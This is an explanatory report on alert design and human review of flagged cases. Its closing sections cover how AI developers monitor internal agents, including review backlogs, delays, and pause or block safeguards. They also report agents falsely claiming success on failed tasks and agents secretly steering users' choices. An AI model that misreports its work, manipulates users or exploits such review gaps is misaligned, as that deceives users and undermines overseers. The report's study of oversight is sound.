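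Drug interaction alerts appear just after the doctor orders the drug. They are clearly relevant then, but the doctor has already chosen a treatment and may have explained it to the patient. Showing the interaction while the doctor is still deciding would make it easier to choose a different treatment.

Clinicians in that study accepted reminders far more often than drug alerts, but this doesn't show that timing caused the difference, because agreeing to a recommended vaccine is a very different decision from abandoning a drug the doctor has just picked. A fairer test would show the same reminder to some clinicians when they open the record and to others when they start writing orders, then compare how many patients in each group receive appropriate care.

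### How far ahead to warn

When an alert warns of an approaching hazard, designers have to consider lead time, which is how long before the hazard the alert arrives, as well as breakpoints in what the person is doing. If a collision is three seconds away, the warning can't be held until the driver reaches a breakpoint.

A warning is useful only if there is still time to act. Suppose a car travels at speed v towards a stopped vehicle, the driver takes r seconds to react, and the brakes slow the car at a constant rate a. To stop in time, the driver needs the warning at least

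r + v / (2a)

seconds before the car would hit the vehicle at its current speed. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking of 6 metres per second squared, this comes to four seconds. A distracted driver who takes a second longer to react needs five.

Earlier warnings leave more time to respond but are more often unnecessary, because the problem is more likely to resolve without them. Suppose cars come within six seconds of a stopped vehicle 1,000 times, and in ten of these the driver hasn't noticed it. A system that warns at six seconds gives 1,000 warnings, of which 1% are needed. By three seconds, most of the attentive drivers will have braked or changed lanes. If 40 of them haven't, a system that warns only at three seconds gives 50 warnings, of which 20% are needed. Its positive predictive value is 20 times as high, but it warns a second too late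 to prevent a crash.

A late warning can still reduce the damage. After a three-second warning, the driver in this example would hit the stopped vehicle at about 19 metres per second instead of 30, with 60% less energy. In the driving simulator study *Collision Warning Timing, Driver Distraction, and Driver Response to Imminent Rear-End Collisions* (Lee, McGehee and colleagues, 2002), distracted drivers who received an early warning avoided more collisions than those who received a late one, and those who received a late one did better than drivers with no warning.

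Drivers judge a warning by what they see, and an attentive driver who was about to brake anyway may regard an early warning as false. The experiment by Lees and Lee suggests that an early alert should identify the hazard to reduce this problem, since drivers trusted unnecessary warnings when they could see what had triggered them.

Some systems can use two lead times instead of one. They can show a quiet notice early, then interrupt the person's work only if the hazard is still there when time runs short. This resembles bounded deferral, with the limit set by the time needed to act.

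### Suggestions from coding assistants

AI coding assistants that offer unrequested help raise the same questions about timing. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied one such assistant in a programming environment made by JetBrains. Fifteen professional developers completed the study, doing their normal work for five days. The assistant suggested code improvements after a developer committed code (saved a finished set of changes to the project's history), rejected an edit by the AI, or made an unclear request to it.

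The assistant intervened 229 times. Developers opened 52% of the 155 suggestions that followed a commit. Of the 39 that followed a declined edit, they opened only 31% and actively dismissed 62%. Kuo and colleagues attribute the gap to timing, because developers who commit have just finished a piece of work and are inclined to review it.

Timing is only one possible reason. A developer who has just rejected the AI's work has good reason not to want more of it, whatever the moment. The suggestions also appeared in different places, as a pop-up in the corner after a commit and as a notice near the cursor in the other cases. Suggestions after unclear requests also came in the middle of a task, but without a recent rejection. Developers opened 46% of those 35 suggestions, too close to 52% to show a difference in so small a sample. The low figure after declined edits may therefore have more to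 do with the rejection than with interrupting a task.

Opening a suggestion doesn't mean that the developer accepted the code or that the code was good. Only 27% of the developers rated the assistant's suggestions as reliable, so a developer who opened every suggestion would still have had to reject many of them.

In the study, developers took an average of 45.4 seconds to respond to the assistant's proposed code in conversations that the assistant had started, and 101.4 seconds in those they had started themselves. These figures compare conversations by who started them, not by whether the suggestion came after a commit or in the middle of a task, although Kuo and colleagues describe the suggestions that got faster responses as well timed. The proposed code also differed: 42% of it consisted of examples that developers would have to adapt when they had started the conversation, compared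 with 15% when the assistant had. The rest was mostly ready to apply. A shorter response time could also mean that developers examined the code less carefully.

Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, studied a much shorter delay, the pause before an assistant offers to complete a line of code. Nine developers used three versions in turn over about two months. The first offered a suggestion after every keystroke. The second waited for a fixed pause of between 0.6 and 1.4 seconds, depending on the day. The third adjusted the pause every minute, shortening it when the developer had recently accepted many suggestions and lengthening it when they had accepted few. It also allowed longer pauses when the developer seemed to be looking for errors rather than writing new code.

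| | After every keystroke | Fixed pause | Adjusted pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 5,460 | 1,225 | 1,032 |
| Share accepted | 4.9% | 15.4% | 18.6% |
| Share rejected within 0.3 seconds | 8.3% | 1.1% | 0.3% |

Most of the improvement came from having a pause at all. Al Awad and colleagues treat a rejection within 0.3 seconds as blind, because the developer has had no time to read the suggestion. Blind rejections explain little of the rise in acceptance, since leaving them out raises the first version's acceptance rate only from 4.9% to 5.3%. Many of the other rejected suggestions probably also came too early, when developers already knew what they wanted to type.

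The further gain from adjusting the pause is less certain. Al Awad and colleagues describe one session with the adjusted pause in which a developer accepted 74 of 266 suggestions. If the totals include that session, the acceptance rate for the rest of the phase was 15.4%, the same as with a fixed pause. Developers also used the versions one after another, so their tasks and their familiarity with the assistant may have changed from one to the next.

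Al Awad and colleagues conclude that the timing of a suggestion is as critical as its content. Their study can't support that comparison, because they set out to vary only the timing. The two are also hard to rank in general, because good timing can't correct a wrong suggestion, and Iqbal and Bailey found that the best moment for a notification depended on its relevance.

If an assistant stops showing suggestions while the developer is typing, the acceptance rate can rise even if the developer judges the remaining suggestions as before, because the developer would have rejected many of those withheld. This still reduces interruptions and computing costs, and the number of suggestions generated for each one accepted fell from 20.4 to 5.4. Al Awad and colleagues also acknowledge that developers sometimes accept code they later have to rewrite and reject code that was correct.

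Better timing could make judgement worse if alerts arrive when people are agreeable rather than attentive. A developer who has just finished a piece of work may have more attention to spare, as the experiments on breakpoints suggest, or may just want to move on. To test which is true, researchers could mix faulty suggestions with sound ones, randomly show each at one of two moments, and compare how many of each kind developers accept at each moment. The scanner experiment by Jenkins and colleagues came close to this design, and its participants answered more accurately when the warning came at the end of the task.

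## Signalling how important an alert is

Designers use colours, sounds and labels such as "critical" to show how much attention an alert deserves. These signals often don't distinguish between how severe the harm would be, how soon someone has to act and how likely the alert is to be true.

### Severity, urgency and likelihood

A single scale of importance might rate two very different alerts as "medium", and neither recipient would know from that rating what to do. For example, screening software might flag a breast scan as suspicious. A missed cancer could be fatal, but most such flags are false, and the patient can usually wait some days for a follow-up test. When a laptop warns that its battery will run out in three minutes, the warning is almost certainly true and the user has to act immediately, but may lose only some unsaved work.

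Severity and likelihood help a person decide whether to respond. Under the earlier rule, responding is better when the PPV exceeds F / (F + M). A likelihood label indicates the PPV, and a severity label indicates M, the harm from a miss. Urgency determines how soon the person needs to respond, and so how long the system can wait for a breakpoint before sending the alert.

Multiplying severity by likelihood loses information too. A 2% chance of losing £10,000 and an 80% chance of losing £250 both cost £200 on average. But someone who acts on the £10,000 alert without checking it will waste the effort 49 times out of 50, compared with one time in five for the £250 alert.

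Existing labels combine these quantities in different ways. Alarm standards for industrial plants base priority on the severity of the consequences and the time available to respond, and leave out likelihood. For drug interactions, the experts in *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* agreed that severity should mainly reflect the risks and benefits of using the two drugs together. One expert wanted a higher severity rating when doctors could easily use another drug. That makes sense for deciding whether to interrupt a doctor, but the rating then no longer describes how bad the harm would be.

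### Matching a sound to the urgency of the situation

Urgency mapping is the principle that an alert should sound as urgent as the situation it reports. Many alerts don't, and *Modeling the perceived urgency of multitone signals* (Haas and Edworthy, 1995) describes a serious mismatch in some workplaces. To correct it, designers need to know which features of a sound make it seem urgent.

Edworthy, Loxley and Dennis (1991), in *Improving auditory warning design*, found that pitch, speed, rhythm and several other features consistently affect how urgent a warning sounds. They then used these results to predict how listeners would rank 13 new warnings, and their predictions closely matched the actual ranking. Hellier, Edworthy and Dennis (1993), in a paper with the same main title, measured the effects of speed, pitch, repetition and inharmonicity (how irregularly a sound's overtones are spaced).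 Hellier (1991) reports in her thesis, *An Investigation into the Perceived Urgency of Auditory Warnings*, that increases in all four raise perceived urgency.

These researchers described the effects with Stevens's power law,

S = kOᵐ,

where O is the physical quantity, such as pulses per second, S is the perceived urgency, and k and m are constants fitted to listeners' ratings. The exponent m shows how strongly urgency responds to a change. If m is 1, doubling the speed doubles the perceived urgency, and if m is 0.5, it raises it by only about 40%.

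Hellier and Edworthy (1989), in *Quantifying the Perceived Urgency of Auditory Warnings*, had 12 students rate the urgency of short bursts of sound from 0 to 100. They fitted exponents of 0.69 for repetition, 0.61 for speed and 0.49 for length. Russo and Jones (2007), in *Urgency is a Non-monotonic Function of Pulse Rate*, report that a 1999 paper by Hellier and Edworthy gave exponents of 1.35 for speed and 0.37 for pitch.

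| Feature | Exponent | Effect of doubling it on perceived urgency | Increase needed to double perceived urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (1999) | 1.35 | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| Repetition (1989) | 0.69 | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |
| Speed (1989) | 0.61 | 1.5 times | 3.1 times |
| Length (1989) | 0.49 | 1.4 times | 4.1 times |
| Pitch (1999) | 0.37 | 1.3 times | 6.5 times |

Speed is a much more practical way to convey urgency than pitch, since a designer would have to raise a 300 Hz tone to almost 2,000 Hz to make it sound twice as urgent. But the two exponents for speed differ by more than a factor of two, so designers should test the finished sounds on listeners rather than rely on the formula alone.

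The exponent for repetition also includes an effect of length, because adding repetitions at a fixed speed makes a warning longer. In the 1989 experiments, the repetition and length bursts had the same numbers of pulses at the same speed, but the repetition bursts alternated between two pitches while the length bursts stayed on one. The higher exponent for repetition therefore suggests that a warning seems more urgent when listeners can hear a pattern repeat.

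Playing pulses of sound faster makes them seem more urgent, but only up to a point. Russo and Jones played 30 people pulses of noise at rates from three to 200 per second. Perceived urgency rose until about 18 pulses per second, fell as the pulses began to merge, and rose again once they formed a tone of increasing pitch. In a second experiment, nine people tracked a target on a screen and pressed a button when they heard the noise. They took about 385 milliseconds to respond at the two peaks of urgency and 524 milliseconds at the slowest rate. That difference of 0.14 seconds could matter to a driver, but would hardly matter to someone who has a minute to review a request.

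More urgent sounds also tend to be more annoying. Earlier research cited in Wiese and Lee's *Auditory alerts for in-vehicle information systems* found that loudness and an abrupt start increase both urgency and annoyance. In the paper's first experiment, 16 people in a driving simulator heard two versions of a collision warning. The version designed to be urgent was 17 decibels louder and had shorter gaps. Drivers found it more annoying but rated the two versions about equally urgent, at 4.9 and 5.0 out of 10. They rated collision warnings as more urgent than email alerts, so they may have judged urgency by what the sound meant.

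Across their two experiments, Wiese and Lee found that highly urgent sounds tended to make drivers release the accelerator sooner, but that annoyance was associated with higher reported workload. The extra workload may be acceptable for a collision warning but not for an email. Marshall, Lee and Austria (2007), in *Alerts for in-vehicle information systems*, similarly conclude that annoyance may deserve as much attention as urgency, particularly when the situation is not very urgent.

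### Showing how likely an alert is to be true

A likelihood display has several grades of alert, such as a red alarm for a probable fault and a yellow warning for a possible one. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested these displays on people who were tracking a target while watching a set of numbers for a signal. They concluded that likelihood displays can help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to their mental load, but the experiment had only four participants.

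In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) ran a larger test with 60 people in the simulated chemical plant described earlier. For every 100 containers, the system gave 68 alerts, of which 43% were true. Half of the participants saw a red light for all 68. The other half saw a red light for 16 alerts, of which 88% were true, and an amber light for the other 52, of which 29% were true.

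When participants couldn't check the containers, those with the plain alarm followed about 70% of the alerts. Those with the graded display followed 99% of the red alarms and 31% of the amber warnings, and made fewer wrong decisions. They also trusted their system more, perhaps because an amber light means only that something may be wrong, so they didn't see a false amber warning as a mistake.

When participants could check alerts, those with the plain alarm checked 92% of them. Those with the graded display also checked 92% of the amber warnings, but checked only 37% of the red alarms and followed the rest without checking. Both groups made equally few errors when they could check. Participants with the graded display completed more orders in the other task, whether or not they could check alerts.

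*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, a follow-up without checking by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, added a third grade. The 44 students knew how often each grade was true. Of the 100 containers, 30 were faulty. The last two rows of the table are estimates that assume students could not tell true alerts from false ones within a grade.

| | Plain alarm | Two grades | Three grades |
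|---|---|---|---|
| Red alarms followed | 38 of 68 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Amber warnings followed | – | – | 12 of 18 |
| Yellow warnings followed | – | 12 of 52 | 1 of 34 |
| Faulty containers repaired | About 16 | About 17 | About 20 |
| Good containers repaired needlessly | About 22 | About 11 | About 9 |

Wiczorek and colleagues found that graded alerts clearly reduced needless repairs but made no significant difference to missed faults. This time, the graded alerts did not help students complete more orders.

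Students almost completely ignored the yellow warnings, the lowest of three grades, although these covered about six of the 30 faulty containers. This was sensible, because only 18% of the yellow warnings were true and the penalties for a miss and a false alarm were equal. If a miss had been ten times as bad as a false alarm, the students should have followed every yellow warning. A display that shows how likely a warning is to be true therefore needs to show severity as well, or people may dismiss unlikely warnings of serious harm.

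Wiczorek and colleagues also suggest that students may have treated yellow like green, in which case a plain alarm with a higher threshold might have worked as well. Such an alarm would have sounded for the 34 containers marked red or amber, of which 23 were faulty. A student who followed every alarm would have made about as many errors as the students with three grades. An extra grade is more useful when people can check, because they can then respond to a low grade by checking instead of ignoring it.

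### Severity tiers for drug alerts

Hospitals often sort drug interaction alerts into tiers by severity. In the best-known comparison, Paterno and colleagues (2009) examined alerts from two hospitals that used the same service to detect interactions. Only one of the hospitals displayed alerts differently depending on their severity. Clinicians there accepted 100% of the most severe alerts, compared with 34% at the other hospital, according to *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*.

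The 100% figure is weak evidence about the effect of labels, because the hospital with tiers used hard stops, which prevent the doctor from continuing with the order, for its most severe alerts. Moderately severe alerts, which doctors could override, are a better test. Clinicians accepted 29% of these at the hospital with tiers and 10% at the other. Tiers may have helped, but the study compared only two hospitals, which may also have differed in their doctors and patients.

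Labelling an alert as severe doesn't guarantee that people will act on it. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts classed as "very severe" at a large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, so most of these were probably reasonable. The software often didn't account for relevant patient data, such as ECG results, and one combination of blood thinners caused almost half of the alerts. The label indicated how serious an interaction could be, not how likely it was to harm the particular patient.

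Hospitals lack a common set of severity levels for drug interaction alerts, so a doctor who changes hospitals may have to relearn what "severe" means. The review in *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions* found no consensus on the number of levels or what to call them. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, which compares three drug databases, calls for a universal system for classifying severity.

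### Alerts that block the task

Stated importance can also determine whether an alert blocks the person's work. In the phishing experiment by Egelman and colleagues, blocking warnings worked better than a passive one. Unlike a hard stop, many blocking alerts let the person override them.

A randomised trial shows both the benefit and the danger of hard stops. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested an alert about combining the blood thinner warfarin with a common antibiotic. Doctors who received the alert dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with 14% in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs.

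Hard stops therefore suit cases where the action is almost never right, or where a person can quickly authorise an exception. They are risky when the doctor has information that the software lacks, as happened at the teaching hospital.

Doctors sometimes want alerts to interrupt them. Medlock, Eslami and colleagues (2017), in *For which clinical rules do doctors want decision support, and why?*, asked 28 Dutch GPs what kind of support they would choose for 20 rules about the care of older patients. The GPs chose only interruptive support, such as a pop-up, in 54% of answers and only quieter support, such as an item on a task list, in 35%. The share who chose only interruptive support ranged from 7% to 75% depending on the rule, which suggests that alerts should not all use the same setting. The survey measured what doctors said they wanted, which might change after they had worked with pop-ups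 for a month.

### When too many alerts have top priority

A top-priority label is useful only if most alerts don't have it. Suppose five of a day's 100 alerts need an immediate response. If only those five have the label, a person who sees it knows to act immediately. If 50 alerts have it, including those five, 45 of them can wait, and people will learn that the label usually doesn't require an immediate response.

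Overuse also makes it harder to deal with urgent alerts in time. In the earlier queue, 29 alerts arrived per hour and each took two minutes on average. Suppose the person now drops any other alert as soon as a top-priority one arrives.

| Share of alerts with top priority | Mean delay for a top-priority alert, including handling |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1 minutes |
| 50% | 3.9 minutes |
| 80% | 8.8 minutes |
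| 100% | 1 hour |

The total amount of work is the same in every row. When few alerts have top priority, nearly all the delay falls on the others, which is harmless if they can wait.

For a system with three levels, EEMUA 191 and ISA-18.2 recommend giving about 5% of alarms high priority, 15% medium and 80% low. At the target rate of one alarm per ten minutes, an operator position would receive about seven high-priority alarms a day. These percentages are rules of thumb, and engineers shouldn't downgrade alarms about dangerous conditions to meet them. A plant where half the alarms have high priority probably needs to reconsider how it assigns priorities.

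Engineers probably overuse high priorities because they may get the blame for an accident if they set an alarm's priority too low, while the harm from setting it too high falls on the operators and is spread over every other alarm. One remedy is for a single group to set priorities for the whole plant, using written criteria for severity and time to respond.

### Stated confidence in AI systems

There is little direct evidence on how people respond to risk labels or stated confidence in alerts from current AI systems. The closest research is on answers that people asked for. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident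 even when the answers were no more accurate. Their estimates became more accurate when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence. This suggests that people can use stated confidence, but it doesn't show whether they would respond well to it in an alert that interrupts other work.

Stated confidence can also become wrong when a system moves from testing to real use. For the detector in the earlier example, the label "95% likely to be true" would be correct in a test where half the cases were dangerous, but far too high in a workplace where danger is rare. Developers therefore need to base the label on how often alerts are true where people use the system.

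## Reviewing flagged cases when few are dangerous

A reviewer can carefully open and read every flagged case and still miss the dangerous one. This is harder to spot afterwards than an ignored alert because the review is logged as complete. Tiredness and inexperience can cause such misses, but so can the rarity of dangerous cases. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare among the cases they inspect, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

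### Rare targets in bags and scans

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in artificial X-ray images of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. At these rates, volunteers checking 1,000 bags would miss 35 of 500 tools when half the bags contained one, but only three of ten when one bag in 100 did. Any given tool was still about four times as likely to be missed when tools were rare, which matters a great deal if the target is a bomb.

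Training doesn't remove the effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped mammograms with known results into radiologists' ordinary work, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in them. Radiologists missed 12% when the same cases were shown in a test session where half the cases had cancer. In ordinary screening in North America, only three or four women in 1,000 have breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

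People who review AI systems mostly read text instead of searching images. In Sawyer and Hancock (2018), people handled emails, a few of them malicious, and caught a smaller share of the malicious ones when these were rarer. The effect therefore occurs with text too, but its size is unknown for text as long as an AI agent's log.

### Stopping early or demanding more evidence

A person searching an image has to decide whether each item they look at is a target, and when they have looked at enough to answer "nothing here". When targets are rare, the searcher may require more evidence before calling something a target, or may inspect less before giving up.

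Demanding more evidence can be rational. Let L be how many times likelier the evidence is if the item is dangerous than if it is harmless. With p, F and M as in the earlier rule for thresholds, reporting the item is the cheaper choice when

L > ((1 − p) / p) × (F / M).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad and half of cases are dangerous, a reviewer should call a case dangerous when the evidence favours danger even slightly. If only 1% of cases are dangerous, the evidence has to favour danger by more than 99 to one. But if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, slightly favourable evidence is enough even at 1%. A reviewer who has learned that nearly every case is harmless, but gives too little weight to the harm from a miss, will therefore require too much evidence before calling a case dangerous.

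The two explanations predict different patterns as targets become rarer.

| Measure | If people stop early | If people demand more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken to answer "nothing here" | Shorter | Little change |
| False alarms | Little change | Fewer |
| Targets missed without being looked at | More | Little change |
| Targets looked at but not recognised | Little change | More |

Eye tracking provides the most direct test. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, for more than a third of the cancers they missed, radiologists never looked at the relevant area, and most misses of rare targets in the laboratory also came from incomplete searches. People also answer "nothing here" faster when targets are rare. Early stopping therefore seems to cause much of the effect, although radiologists had looked at many of the cancers they missed.

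After hundreds of "no" answers, a person may miss a dangerous case by pressing "no" out of habit before taking in what they saw. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that this explains the prevalence effect in some circumstances. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people missed few rare targets once they could correct their last answer, but in later experiments with luggage images, people still missed many targets when they had this option. An undo button is still an easy precaution to add.

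People may miss rare targets because they stop searching too early, but attempts to make them search for longer have mostly failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of these attempts. A display that showed people which areas they hadn't looked at did not make their searches more thorough. Neither a forced delay before answering nor showing half of the items at a time eliminated the low-prevalence effect. Filming people as they searched improved their detection overall but left the gap between rare and common targets as wide as before. An employer would still welcome that improvement, because the aim in practice is to miss fewer dangerous cases.

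Rewards may help too. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when targets earned unequal rewards than when all earned the same. But when reward and prevalence had opposing effects, the effect of prevalence was stronger.

### Attention over a long watch

People also miss more signals the longer they keep watch, which is called the vigilance decrement. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth studied it with a test based on the work of wartime radar operators. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and reported the rare jumps that were twice as long as usual. They missed more of these jumps after the first half-hour. The decline disappeared when they alternated half-hours of watching and rest, or when someone told them whether they had caught each jump.

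A reviewer with a queue can take a break without missing anything, because an X-ray image or a log stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. A double jump lasts only a moment, so live monitoring needs a second person to take over during breaks. Breaks don't make dangerous cases more common, though, so a rested reviewer may still stop searching too soon.

Reviewing logs may be especially tiring. Parasuraman (1979) found that people became worse over time at telling signals from noise when events came quickly and they had to compare each one with something held in memory. Someone who checks an agent's actions against its original instructions makes that kind of comparison repeatedly.

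### Planting test cases

Airport X-ray machines in many countries sometimes project a fake weapon into the image of a real bag. If the screener reports it, the machine immediately shows that it was a test. Security agencies use this system, called Threat Image Projection, mainly to train screeners and monitor them individually. Becker and colleagues tested whether fake targets also help people find real ones.

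In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of images. When the researchers added 50 test images to every 250 ordinary ones and pointed out each T afterwards, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary images without raising more false alarms. It didn't matter whether the test images came in one batch or were spread throughout the session.

In earlier work, however, the only remedy that helped also increased false alarms. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved the detection of rare ones. Reviewers of ambiguous cases should probably expect more false alarms as well, because a vague shape in a suitcase is harder to confirm once seen than a T.

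The second experiment showed a more serious limit. Students searched for two targets, a T and an O. When every planted target was a T, they found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os. The benefit for each letter grew with that letter's share of the planted targets.

Becker and colleagues then tracked the eyes of 32 students to find out why. Four fifths of the planted targets were now of one kind. Planting targets raised the share of real targets found from 68% to about 76%, but students did not search more thoroughly. With or without planted targets, they looked at about 17 of the 24 items before correctly answering that there was no target. They were also about as likely as before to look at a target without recognising it. They did change the order of their search, looking first at items that resembled the more common planted target. A fourth experiment suggested that the benefit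 came from making targets seem more common rather than from the feedback.

These results suggest that if every planted case is sabotaged code, reviewers of AI agents may get better at spotting sabotaged code but no better at spotting an agent that sends private data to the wrong person. The planted cases have to cover the dangers that matter, including ones nobody has seen yet, which are hard to plant because there are no examples to copy.

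Making dangerous cases seem common also requires planting many of them. In the first experiment's sessions with scattered test images, targets appeared in 25% of all images. Where real danger is very rare, reaching that share would take one planted case for every three real ones, or 100 extra cases for someone who reviews 300 a day. Far fewer are enough to monitor performance, but the results are imprecise. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted cases, the measured detection rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

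### Second readers

If two reviewers each miss 30% of dangerous cases at random, only 9% will get past both. But if some cases are hard for everyone, both reviewers will tend to miss those, and the second will add little. *Errors in visual search* found that misses of clearly visible targets were almost completely random, while misses of faint ones were more consistent. A second reviewer should therefore help most with dangers that are obvious once someone looks, and least with subtle ones.

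Becker and colleagues cite one study in which adding a second searcher reduced the prevalence effect and another in which it did not. In the second study, the pair worked together, so their answers may not have been independent. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases was no better for sensitivity than having two people screen each case. That still favours planted cases if they cost less than a second salary. A second person also adds false alarms. If two people each wrongly flag 10% of harmless cases at random, and either can stop a case, together they will stop 19% of harmless cases.

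### When a machine has already scored the case

Reviewers of flagged cases usually see the system's assessment before they form their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews two biases this can cause. In automation bias, people accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. In anchoring, they agree with a suggestion more often if they see it before making up their own minds.

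A score or label can also change what people look for. A reviewer who reads "possible data leak" will search for a leak and may overlook a deleted backup. A reviewer who reads "low risk" will expect danger to be unlikely, as when few cases are dangerous, and may stop searching early or demand more evidence before judging a case dangerous. The search experiments make this effect of a "low risk" label plausible, but they did not test such labels.

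It is sensible for reviewers to take an accurate score into account. In the formula above, the score changes p for that case, and the reviewer's own evidence determines L. The calculation goes wrong if the score and the reviewer's evidence rest on the same information. For example, if a machine rates a transaction as risky because it came from a new address, and the reviewer becomes more confident after noticing the new address, the reviewer has counted the same clue twice.

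People are most useful when they know something that the machine does not. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Software gave each report a risk score, but a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. This was true even when overriding the score required a supervisor's approval.

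The screeners could use what the caller had told them as well as the family's records. The study is good evidence that experienced staff with other information can resist a wrong score, though they did not catch every error. It is weaker evidence about someone who sees only a score and a summary produced by the same software.

In a trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin at Anthropic, AI agents were secretly assigned an option to favour, and the people using them chose that option 86% of the time. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, cite this as a sign that people may formally approve a decision without really making it. Showing how much of the figure was due to persuasion would require comparing it with how often people chose the same options without the agent's influence.

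Reviewers can reduce anchoring by recording a judgement before they see the score. This takes longer, so it suits a sample of cases or the most serious ones better than a whole queue.

### Security analysts' queues

Security operations centres are the nearest large example of people reviewing machine flags all day. Their analysts investigate alerts from software that watches an organisation's computers for intruders. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed and interviewed analysts for *99% False Positives*. The analysts complained of very many false positives, but they often used the term for what the researchers call benign triggers. These are alerts where the software correctly detected the behaviour it was looking for, but the behaviour had a legitimate explanation. For instance, an administrator copying thousands of files to a new server may look just like a thief.

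Benign triggers are nuisance alerts, so a more sensitive detector won't remove them. The software needs information about what is normal in the organisation, such as which administrators are moving files this week. If it doesn't have that information, the analyst has to find it. The same problem arises with AI agents, since deleting a database can be a disaster or the assigned task, depending on the project.

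Software can also rank cases so that people review the most likely problems first. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested this on false successes, in which an AI agent claims to have completed a task that it has failed. A simple statistical detector flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs and caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were correct. These figures imply that about 7% of all runs were false successes. In 1,000 runs, 50 of the 100 flagged runs would be false successes, and about 19 more would be among the 900 unflagged runs.

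Ranking cases this way should also make the reviewer's task easier, because it raises the prevalence of false successes among the runs they review from 7% to 50%. False successes are much harder to find among the unflagged runs, where the prevalence is only 2%. The choice of detector also matters, since the best of the language models that the researchers tried as judges caught 13% of the false successes at the same flag rate, barely more than the 10% that random selection would find.

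### People who review flags on AI agents

AI developers use automated monitors to watch the agents working inside their own companies, and people review some of what the monitors flag. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compiled figures the companies have published. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every 1,000. People review about 50 of them, after other AI tools have filtered and summarised them.

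This arrangement limits how many serious cases even perfect reviewers can catch. If 200 of a week's flagged transcripts were serious, people who read 50 could catch at most a quarter of them. If only ten were serious and the filter passed on all ten, 20% of the transcripts reviewers read would be serious, making those cases much easier to find than in the full set. How many serious cases reviewers catch therefore depends heavily on the filter and the summaries. Anthropic acknowledges that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summaries or the human review.

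There can be too many flagged cases for people to read. While investigating cybersecurity incidents that involved its models, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts. The first scan flagged 9.2 million, which its AI model Claude then reviewed. At one minute each, one person would have needed about 77 working years to read them. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about.

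Review delays vary widely. Anthropic reports that people almost always review a transcript within a week, and within a few days early in a model's deployment. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Faster alerts would have saved little time there, but letting the reviewer pause the agent before investigating might have saved a lot.

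A surge of flags could lengthen these delays. Pistillo and colleagues point out that 5,000 flags from one incident would take almost two years to clear at 50 a week. They acknowledge that a company could speed up reviews in an emergency. The rate of 50 a week is also the reviewers' current pace rather than a measured limit.

Some newer safeguards act before anyone reviews the flag. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for a model that can work alone for long periods. The monitor follows the whole sequence of actions, because steps that each look acceptable can lead to something the user would not approve of. When it detects a problem, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alert was false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a stricter design for security tests,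 in which a classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Pausing or ending the task makes a slow review much less dangerous, although a false alarm then disrupts more work.

OpenAI tested its monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It says it has since tuned the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions. But the post doesn't report how often the monitor paused a session, how often it was wrong or how long users took to respond. The replay also doesn't test whether users can tell a true alert from a false one, which is a concern because users want the task finished and may be too ready to decide that the monitor was wrong.

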